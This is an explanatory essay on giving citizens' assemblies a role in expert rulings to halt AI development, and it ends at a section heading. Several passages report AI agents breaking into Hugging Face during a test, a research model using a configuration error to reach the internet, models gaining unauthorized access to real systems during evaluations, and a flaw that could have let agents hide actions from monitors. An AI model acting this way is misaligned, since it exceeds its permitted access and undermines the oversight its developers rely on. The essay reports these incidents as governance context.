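# Citizens' assemblies as a democratic check on expert rulings to halt AI development

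## Expert halt rulings and citizens' panels: what each is

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, picked by lottery to resemble the wider population, who spend several weekends or more learning about a public question, discussing it and voting on recommendations. Governments have convened assemblies on issues including abortion, climate policy and nuclear power. Some people who work on AI governance now propose giving such groups a part in the decision if a body of experts finds that work on an AI system has become too dangerous to continue. The citizens might set the terms of the decision in advance, confirm it, review it afterwards or audit the experts who made it.

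No citizens' assembly has reviewed an expert ruling to halt AI development, because no public body yet has the power to order a halt based on such a ruling. The evidence has to come from similar cases, in which citizens' panels dealt with an expert commission, a suspended building project or a disputed law. How well those cases apply to AI depends on what the experts would be ruling on and on what a citizens' panel does between its first meeting and its vote.

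### What a halt ruling would contain

A halt ruling is a formal finding by an expert body that the training or deployment of an AI system must stop. Training is the long computation that produces the system, and deployment is its release to users. The ruling requires a capability trigger, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that calls for a halt if the system crosses it. Testers measure the system against the trigger, the experts rule on the results, and training or deployment then stops.

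AI companies already write triggers for themselves. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, concluded that a model called Astra had crossed one from its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a broad goal.

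Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. While working on those, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Human experts then directed it to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke both. On 1 September OpenAI announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

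Yet OpenAI also announced that it would release Astra soon. Crossing the trigger had brought delays and stricter controls, and OpenAI now judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Whether a model can break into a hardened browser is mostly a question of fact that a good test can largely answer, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a question of value. For instance, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor. No test can establish whether 91.5% is high enough, because that depends on how bad the harm from the other 8.5% might be, who would suffer it, and what defenders of computer systems lose if they cannot have the model.

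The line between the two questions is leakier than it looks. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how certain the experts must be before they rule. Let *p* be the probability that the system really is dangerous, *H* the harm if work goes on and it is, and *C* the cost of a false alarm, meaning a halt ruling against a system that was not in fact dangerous. If a halt would fully prevent the harm, halting has the lower expected cost when

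*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a one percent chance of danger is enough to justify stopping. If the two are equally bad, the experts should halt development only if danger is more likely than not. Experts can estimate the probability of danger, *p*, and describe what would happen in either case. But no instrument can put the harm, *H*, and the false alarm, *C*, on one scale, which would mean weighing, for example, a crippled hospital network against a medicine that arrives two years late. Two panels could therefore agree on every test result and still make opposite rulings.

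Much of the case for a citizens' panel rests on leaving the factual question to the experts and the value question to the citizens. A real ruling might not separate the two cleanly. An expert body that reports only that the evidence is strong enough has already chosen a ratio of *C* to *H*, perhaps without noticing.

### Who can stop AI work today

For the most part, the companies developing AI are the ones who can halt it. According to *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading AI developers have set thresholds that trigger extra caution, but they share no common benchmark. Two of those companies stopped some of their own work in 2026.

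In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately suspended the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra might reach the Critical level.

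Another pause came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's figure of 11 days for the pause and puts its start at about 20 September.

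Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had restarted by that date, though some environments were still waiting for manual review.

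In each of the summer pauses, the company itself decided to stop and set its own conditions for starting again. Neither company's account names the executive or committee that gave the order. The closest thing to a published procedure is an OpenAI rule for individual alerts. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

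OpenAI and Anthropic also reached different judgments. In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, since they were judging different models, but no outside body had the standing to compare the two cases and confirm this.

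A company can also take back a promise to stop. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On the government's role in the Astra delay, the same article quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans.

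Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but they cannot give the laboratories orders. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding independent evaluators inside the laboratories, and Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to do it. Those evaluators will work there at the laboratories' invitation. In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times carried the story.

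The United States government did force a stop in 2026. On 12 June it directed Anthropic to suspend access to two released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood the reason to be a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, and considered it minor. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

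This order covered access to finished models, not training. It also did not look much like a halt ruling in other respects, because it had no publicly fixed trigger and no expert finding that outsiders could examine. The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis is a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department has used that power fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

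A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a more regular power. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Defying an order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover only systems that a company offers to others, and it would exclude incidents in structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill would leave the decision to a cabinet member rather than an expert body.

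Other American steps are weaker still. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In November, a business leaders' group was still asking for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

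The European Union comes closer to expert halt rulings. Article 68 of its AI Act establishes a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission then decides whether to act. It may investigate, and under Article 93 it may ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that fails to comply. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall concerns a model's place on the European market, so it would not clearly cover training a model that nobody has yet put on sale.

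At the global level, the UN has an expert panel and a forum of governments on AI, neither of which can order a company to do anything. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which all 193 member states created, has 40 researchers and released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) explains that the panel builds the evidence and a separate Global Dialogue among governments turns it into direction for policymakers. The Dialogue next meets in May 2027, when its chairs are to work towards "common understandings", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

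### How a mini-public works

Researchers use "mini-public" for any group of ordinary people chosen by lot to learn about an issue, discuss it and give a verdict. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, often of about 50 to 200 people. A citizens' jury is usually much smaller and answers one narrow question in a few days. Selection by lot is called sortition, and in practice it is rarely a plain lottery.

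Organisers of a citizens' panel write to thousands of randomly drawn addresses, and most people ignore the invitation. Those who accept give their age, sex, region, education and perhaps their opinion on the subject. A second lottery then picks the members from these volunteers, with quotas so that the group matches the population. Suppose 10,000 letters bring 400 volunteers for 100 seats, and 60% of the volunteers have university degrees in a country where 30% of adults do. A plain lottery would seat about 60 graduates. With quotas, 30 seats go to the 240 graduates and 70 to the 160 non-graduates, so each graduate has a 12.5% chance of a seat and each non-graduate about 44%. The organisers apply quotas for all the traits at once, usually with software.

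The quotas correct only for the traits they include. People who accept an invitation may have more free time, more trust in government or stronger feelings about AI than those who decline. Organisers try to reduce these differences by paying members and covering travel and childcare.

In the learning phase, which comes next, members hear and question witnesses (scientists, officials, campaigners and people the decision would affect), and in many assemblies they can ask for more. Whoever picks the first list of witnesses has a good deal of influence, so organisers often give the job to an advisory group with members from opposing sides. Between hearings, members talk in groups of perhaps seven to ten. A facilitator at each table keeps the discussion on the question and draws out people who have not spoken, and the organisers reshuffle the tables to prevent cliques. The groups draft recommendations,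 which the whole assembly amends and votes on, often by secret ballot. A report with the vote counts then goes to the authority that asked for it, which has normally promised to respond but seldom to follow the recommendations.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, compiled nearly 300 cases for its 2020 study *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*. Citizens' juries and panels averaged 34 members and about four days of meetings, spread over five weeks. Citizens' assemblies averaged 90 members and almost 19 days, spread over 47 weeks, though these averages come from a handful of cases. By November 2021 the OECD's count had reached almost 600, according to DemNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies and uses that term for all these bodies. Larger and longer ones cost more, but costs vary a great deal even among national bodies. The British climate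 assembly of 2020 cost roughly half a million pounds, while its French counterpart cost more than five million euros.

A panel's size also affects its verdict. If 55% of the public would back a halt after going through the same learning as the panel, a random panel of 100 would still fail to produce a majority for it about 18 times in 100, and a panel of 34 about one time in three. These figures treat the votes as independent, which they are not, because members spend days talking to each other. Some assemblies guard against narrow or lucky majorities by requiring a supermajority, such as 75%. The outcome of a halt ruling can then depend on whether the supermajority is needed to stop the work or to let it continue.

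### The complaint about unelected experts, and the reply

The case for involving citizens starts with the objection that nobody would have elected an expert body whose ruling to halt AI development would affect nearly everybody, including patients, workers, investors and whole countries that hope to catch up. This might not matter much if the ruling were purely factual, since few people want a vote on whether a bridge will hold. But the ruling also contains a judgment about how much risk is tolerable and for the sake of what, and expertise in computer security gives no special authority over that. DemNext applies the point widely, arguing that company owners, tech workers, experts and politicians cannot settle such questions alone.

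The complaint also applies to the present arrangement, in which voters did not choose the people at OpenAI and Anthropic who decided when training should resume. In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". Such a process could meet all of these conditions without a citizens' panel or any other public participation.

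The complaint that expert commissioners are unelected also applies to citizens picked by lottery. Voters cannot remove these citizens, who answer to no one for the result after the panel's last weekend. An expert commissioner is usually appointed by a government that voters can remove, which provides weak accountability, but more than a lottery does. Defenders of sortition argue that an equal chance of selection is itself a democratic credential. Opponents question why being drawn at random should entitle a hundred people to decide for millions.

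## What has been proposed for AI, and five jobs a citizens' panel could do

Citizens' panels are unelected, and how much that matters depends on what they do. A hundred people who advise a government on how much risk to accept take little power from anyone, but they take a lot if their vote decides whether a laboratory may restart its largest training run. Advocates of public involvement in AI often don't say what role the public would have. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complained that few critics of the present arrangement had set out a clear democratic alternative, and asked that any new structure at least be representative, transparent and accountable. A panel could meet all three requirements while doing any of five different jobs.

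### Five points at which citizens could come in

Each job belongs to a different moment in the life of a halt ruling.

| Job | When the citizens meet | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the terms in advance | Before any system comes near a capability trigger | How much risk is tolerable, and what level of ability should call for a halt |
| Prior ratification | After the experts rule, before the halt takes effect | Whether the halt should start at all |
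| Review after the halt | While an interim halt is in force | Whether to confirm, change or end it |
| Lifting the halt | When someone proposes to restart the work | Whether the developer has done enough to resume |
| Audit | After the episode | Whether the experts followed their own rules and treated the evidence fairly |

Citizens answer almost the same question under prior ratification as under review after the halt. Under prior ratification, however, the laboratory keeps working while they deliberate, because the halt has no force until the panel approves it. Under review, the work has already stopped. If changing the status quo takes a supermajority, the choice of design can decide the outcome even when the members' opinions are the same. Suppose a change takes 75 votes out of 100, and 60 members favour a halt. Under prior ratification, the 60 fall short and the work continues. Under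 review, the 40 who want to end the halt fall short and the work stays stopped.

Reviewing a halt and lifting one are also easy to confuse. In a review, held soon after the experts' ruling, citizens judge whether the experts were justified. Lifting a halt comes up when something has changed, such as when the developer has built a new safeguard. Citizens could reasonably find that the experts were right to stop the work in March and that the developer has done enough to restart it in September.

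The jobs also require different information. A panel that sets terms in advance can work almost entirely from public material. A panel that ratifies or reviews a halt needs to see at least some of the evidence that convinced the experts, which may be dangerous to share. For example, it would not be safe to give a hundred people drawn by lot the details of flaws like the two that Astra found until someone had repaired them. An audit panel needs the same evidence, but it meets later, when the details may no longer be dangerous.

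### Setting the terms in advance

Most proposals give citizens the first job. Much of that job consists of value judgments, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently illustrated when he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin quotes the remark and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade, and that most people would refuse it. Her second claim is a guess, and the purpose of a panel would be to ask people properly what they would accept.

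Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, has the most ambitious plan for consulting the public. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI. Landemore replied in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, that the statement treated society only as a beneficiary. She proposed a global constitution for AI, which people would write in three tiers.

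In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want the technology to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a short interim draft within months. The results could be broken out by region, because Landemore expects real disagreement. For example, she associates the West with concern for privacy and precaution, and finds an emphasis on development and control over data more common in Africa and India. In the second tier, people would deliberate with each other online, with AI facilitators, and would test the first draft and sometimes replace it. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a concluding global assembly that could "ratify, amend or supersede" the earlier texts. Landemore suggests that the United Nations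 convene the global assembly.

She would prefer to go straight to the slow version. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made the case for sortition three years earlier, and she recalls that the three of them called for a worldwide process held in person. She now doubts that there is time. With the tiers, the world would at least have the first draft if powerful AI arrives quickly, and the slower bodies would take over if it doesn't.

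Landemore raises several objections to the first tier herself. Chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. The models that summarise their answers also have their own leanings. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent. It is also hard to see how a model turns millions of answers into one text. She would have several models debate each other, to leave a record of their disagreements, and then have people correct the result in the later tiers.

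These remedies work less well for halt rulings than for the general question of what AI is for. The laboratories would run the first consultation, and anything on a list of what AI must never do is also grounds for stopping their work. The later tiers are supposed to correct this conflict of interest, but a halt ruling is most likely when capabilities are advancing fast, and the company-run draft may then be the only one that exists.

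The constitution would also not bind anyone as a treaty does. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke. States or companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable arrangements for chips. An expert body could cite the constitution when explaining a ruling but couldn't derive the ruling from it, because a principle such as "AI must not endanger hospitals" is too general to serve as a capability trigger. Someone would still have to turn the principle into a statement as specific as OpenAI's definition of the Critical level.

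Citizens could come closer to setting a trigger if the organisers asked them a narrower question. The experts' decision depends on the ratio between the harm if dangerous work continues, *H*, and the harm from a false alarm, *C*. Few people could put a figure on either, but a panel could discuss how many needless halts it would accept for each one that prevented *H*. If it settled on nine, it would in effect have set *H* at nine times *C*, and the experts should then order a halt whenever they put the chance of danger above 10%. The number would differ for different dangers, and members might change their minds after hearing how a needless halt would harm patients or workers. But a panel can debate such a number over a few weekends, and the experts could then apply it without having to choose it.

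Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has made a more detailed proposal than Landemore's, for a smaller task. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. AI companies use "constitution" to mean a document that states the values and directives a model should follow. After three months of briefings, the Council would choose three constitutions from those submitted by laboratories, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model to follow one of the three. Other companies would have no legal obligation to do so, but Frazier expects few laboratories to give up the contracts.

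The Council would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would vet the training material, test models trained under each constitution and watch for new risks. If capabilities advanced so far that a constitution was no longer adequate, the centre could reconvene the Council and suggest amendments. The proposal sketches how experts could notice a change and citizens could then decide what to do about it. A system of halt rulings would also need this, because tests go out of date, as OpenAI found with Astra, and triggers can too. But Frazier's citizens would choose only how models should behave, with no say in whether a company may train a more capable one, and a company could escape the scheme by giving up federal contracts.

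An earlier plan, the Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA), would have given citizens something closer to a legislature. In this non-profit body, a general assembly of ordinary people from around the world would write rules for AI companies, a governance committee would carry them out and an arbitration mechanism would settle disputes. Its founders say that companies must be accountable for breaching the assembly's codes. They cite the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No company has to recognise such a body, so the founders would first need to persuade the firms they want to regulate to accept its authority.

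### The stag hunt and the credible witness

All of these plans assume that somebody could enforce a halt. A month after her three-tier plan, Landemore addressed that problem in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first minister of digital affairs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had recently called for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. Landemore and Tang argue that such agreement would not stop the race, because American laboratories compete with each other within a larger race between the United States and China. Laboratories and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules on competition between the American laboratories.

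Landemore and Tang think a stag hunt describes races like these better than the prisoner's dilemma, which many people use. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, which game theorists take from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a party of hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone keeps to their post. Any of them could instead catch a hare, a poor meal but a certain one, and the stag would then escape. All the hunters prefer the stag, and they go after hares only when they stop trusting each other. In the AI version, the stag is a pace of development slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one laboratory or country can take by racing alone.

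A small calculation shows what the argument needs. Let *V* be the value to a player when everybody slows down, *h* the value of racing when others race too, and *T* the value of racing while the others hold back. A player who holds back while others race gets nothing. If the player thinks that the others will hold back with probability *q*, slowing down is the better choice when

*qV* > *qT* + (1 − *q*)*h*.

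In Rousseau's parable a hare is worth the same whatever the others do, so *T* equals *h*. With *V* = 10 and *h* = 4, a player should slow down if it is more than 40% confident that the others will too. If there are five others and each might independently race, it has to be about 83% confident in each of them, which helps explain why a hunt can fail even though everyone wants the stag. If the temptation *T* rises to 9, the player needs 80% confidence in the others as a group. If *T* rises to 11, which is more than the shared slowdown is worth, the player should race even if it is certain that everyone else has stopped, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

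The case for assurance therefore depends on *V* being larger than *T*. Landemore and Tang believe it is, because a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". A government that doesn't believe in the danger will see a lead simply as a gain. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and the White House adviser David Sacks told the laboratories they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, partly in reply to Amodei's call to keep advanced chips from China. Amodei himself wrote that laboratories in democratic countries could not slow down by more than America's lead over China.

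Amodei's condition fits a stag hunt, since he would go slower if he could trust the other side to do the same. The reactions in Washington and Beijing are harder to interpret. A government would keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a stag hunt if it distrusted the other side, so their conduct alone can't show which game they are in. That depends on what each government would do if it were sure the other had stopped, and neither has been in that situation.

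Where the stag hunt does apply, Landemore and Tang think the players need assurance rather than coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit to their offices could provide the verification. But the laboratories invite these evaluators in and define the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to trust them, and rival governments have even less. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments.

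Congress might weaken the first half of that complaint. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would by law place outside evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, says outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, and a paper she co-wrote warns that the companies might capture them. The Chinese government would also see even a perfect evaluator as American.

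A citizens' assembly would be independent, but it could not inspect data centres itself. It would have to rely on evaluators for its facts, so it could hardly be more reliable than they are. It could vouch for how the evidence was gathered and judge, without a stake in either side's victory, whether the evidence shows that everyone is keeping to the agreement. That might help a good deal if two governments both want to slow down and need someone to trust. The assembly would do little to persuade a government that the danger is real, which scientists could probably do better. The Chinese government also might not trust a body whose main credential, an equal chance of selection, comes from democratic theory.

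The idea of using a global assembly to slow the AI race is older than the September essay. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hoped that such an assembly could educate and activate millions of people and bring public voices into a debate that has very few. They see the assembly as a source of pressure on governments, whereas Landemore and Tang want governments to be able to rely on it. That role is more demanding, because a body that campaigns for a slowdown would have trouble being accepted as a neutral witness to one.

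The stag-hunt argument supports more than one of the five jobs. A credible witness could help countries agree the terms in advance, confirm that both sides have really halted, or certify that it is safe to resume. The case for a witness is strongest during a halt that several countries have accepted, because each then fears that another is cheating, so the argument supports review and lifting more than prior ratification.

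### Auditing the experts, and the case for stopping there

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often discuss risks from AI, assigns jobs to citizens more carefully than the other proposals. It was written by someone who came to like assemblies through a school that practised Quaker consensus and through the French climate convention. The post divides AI governance into four tasks and gives assemblies two of them outright: stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. These are the first and last rows of the table above.

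The author would keep citizens out of the technical diagnosis of an incident because assemblies are too slow, their members usually lack the specialised knowledge, and sharing the necessary details with a large group could itself create a risk. For the fourth task, choosing an emergency response, the author suggests a compromise in which an assembly sets the limits of emergency action beforehand and officials then act quickly within them.

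The argument works well against asking citizens to redo the experts' tests. Prior ratification doesn't require that, since a panel could accept the experts' estimate of the danger and vote only on whether it justifies stopping. But a ruling might not separate the estimate from the value judgment, and members would then have to reopen the technical part to find the judgment. This would be easier if an earlier assembly had set an acceptable ratio of false alarms, because later panels could check the ruling against it. The argument's point about speed is also much weaker once an interim halt is in force, because the emergency response has already happened.

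A panel that reviews the experts' conduct afterwards would find it hard to judge them by results. If an expert body halts a training run and nothing terrible follows, the ruling may have prevented a disaster or it may have been a false alarm. With almost no evidence to tell which, the panel might punish the experts for a success that looks like an overreaction. It could do better by checking whether they applied the published trigger, disclosed their financial ties, recorded dissent and heard from the developer. A lay person with access to the files can answer these questions, much as a juror can.

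Existing proposals don't give an audit panel a way to obtain the files it would need. Accountability is one of the three aims of the Citizens' Track, a campaign to build public deliberation into international AI governance. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), sees it as coming from "social license, community audit and hard civic power". The white paper's main request to governments is for "docking points", places in official processes where decision-makers commit to hear, consider and engage with the findings of citizens' deliberations. The first targets are the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. A docking point could put an audit panel's report before decision-makers, but the panel would still need someone to compel an expert body or a company to hand over its records.

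The campaign presented its white paper in Geneva in July 2026, around the first Global Dialogue. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Iswe Foundation, which works on global assemblies. Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data, acts as interim secretariat, according to the Citizens' Track on AI. In late July the organisers issued recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September they held workshops, online and in the United States, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. So far the campaign has worked to let many communities discuss AI and to get governments to listen, which is different from reviewing particular decisions by particular experts.

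### Voting on the halt itself

Very few proposals, if any, would have citizens ratify a halt ruling. Landemore uses the word "ratify" in her three-tier plan, but the final assembly would ratify drafts of a constitution. Frazier's council would also vote on constitutions, and the Forum proposal would leave the emergency decision to officials.

In 2024, Connected by Data set out five options for global public deliberation on AI, one of which comes fairly close to a citizens' check on expert rulings. In this "deliberative review", citizens would examine scientific reports about AI. The other four, as described in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), have less to do with expert findings. One would produce consensus reports and a "cultural wave" to shape how people talk about AI. Another would have partners around the world run local dialogues on a common framework. A third would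 gather opinion at scale through digital platforms, and a fourth would pay existing bodies, such as a standing climate assembly, to take up AI topics.

The structure of a deliberative review suits a halt ruling, because experts write first and citizens respond. The UN's scientific panel on AI would give such a review a regular supply of reports, but the stakes of reviewing them are much lower. A scientific report describes what researchers know and how sure they are, and readers can take months to comment on it without AI development stopping or starting. A halt ruling applies to one company and one system, and that company will probably contest it. Citizens who had reviewed several scientific reports would know the subject better, but they wouldn't have practised deciding under that pressure.

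Antoine Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* responds to a series of essays in which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once AI can replace human labour, powerful people will lose their reasons to invest in the rest of the population, much as oil revenue lets some rulers ignore their citizens. Vergne thinks elections move too slowly to prevent this, so he proposes standing citizens' juries that would work in parallel, each on one part of the problem: safety review, economic transition, rights and justice, and the global commons. A "meta-jury" would resolve conflicts between them, and an open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert brief.

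A standing safety jury would remove one obstacle to both ratification and review, because its members would already be recruited and trained when experts called for a halt. The meta-jury would also be useful, because the safety jury and the economic jury might well disagree about a halt that protected hospitals but led to job losses. But Vergne doesn't specify whether the safety jury could delay a halt, end one or only comment on it, how long members would serve, or who would have to obey them. The open ledger also conflicts with his safety jury, because some expert briefs on a dangerous system should not be published.

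One older proposal would bring citizens closer to the decision to halt AI than any of these. Under OpenAI's unusual structure, a board with a mission to serve humanity was supposed to control the for-profit company. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested replacing the appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world, or adding the assembly to them. Landemore and Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation recalled the proposal in early 2024 in *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, published by Democracy Without Borders.

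Because companies hold the power to halt most AI work today, an assembly with a board's powers could ratify a pause, review it or refuse to end it without any new law. But the assembly would then be the decision-maker, and somebody else would have to check it. Its members would share responsibility for the company's survival, which would give them a reason to restart work. It would also govern only one laboratory, so competitors would carry on during a halt.

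Several parts of prior ratification and review after the halt therefore still need to be designed. These include who calls the panel, how many days it has, what it may see, how the developer argues its case, what majority the panel needs, and what happens if it doesn't reach one. As the 60-to-40 example shows, that last choice alone can reverse a result. Prior ratification also leaves a dangerous system in operation until the vote.

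### Ending a halt

Many prominent people have already signed a call for public consent before AI work resumes. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, proposes a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would remain until there is a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Scientists would thus judge whether development will be safe and controllable, and the public would have something like a veto on lifting the ban.

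The statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in. An opinion poll would be the cheapest way. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Using such a poll to decide whether to lift a halt would raise several problems. The question combined two pauses that a person could easily want separately. Nobody has fixed what share would count as "strong" buy-in, and people's answers today are little guide to how they would judge a particular safeguard that a developer offers next year. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), an introduction to an interview with Tang, makes the general point that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge different proposals.

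A citizens' assembly would give a more considered answer to a more exact question, but it is less clear whether that answer would measure buy-in. Members vote after weeks of hearings, so their verdict is evidence of what the public might think if everyone had had the same chance to learn. An assembly could approve a restart by 80 votes to 20 while most of the country remained opposed, and a reader of the statement could fairly object that buy-in means the consent of the actual public. A referendum would meet that objection, but voters would be far less prepared than assembly members. The statement also doesn't specify which countries' public counts, and a worldwide ban would need an answer to that before members could be chosen by lottery.

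The closest precedent for a citizens' panel ending a halt in dangerous research comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. Biologists had learned to splice genes from one species into another, and in 1976 the city argued bitterly over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for this work. The city council asked for a moratorium on the riskier experiments, and the city set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. According to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), the board held hearings for months and then let the research go ahead under safeguards much like those scientists had recommended at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

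The city appointed the board's members, so it was not a mini-public, and one board can't show whether members chosen by lottery would have reached the same verdict. Observer gives the clear rules much of the credit for Cambridge's later success in biotechnology, but the city also had Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which would have attracted companies under many sets of rules. The board does show that lay people can attach conditions to a restart, which is a more useful power than a plain yes or no. Its conditions mostly concerned how a laboratory contained its organisms, which a city inspector could check in person. For an AI system, the conditions might concern how a model behaves when nobody is watching it, and a panel would need evaluators it trusted to check whether the developer had complied.

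## South Australia, 2016: citizens review an expert commission on nuclear waste

The Cambridge board's conclusions were close to what scientists had already recommended. Forty years later, in South Australia, a panel chosen by lottery rejected the main recommendation of an official expert inquiry. This is the closest precedent for citizens reviewing an expert finding, although those experts wanted the state to start a project, while a halt ruling would require a company to stop its work.

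### The commission and its condition

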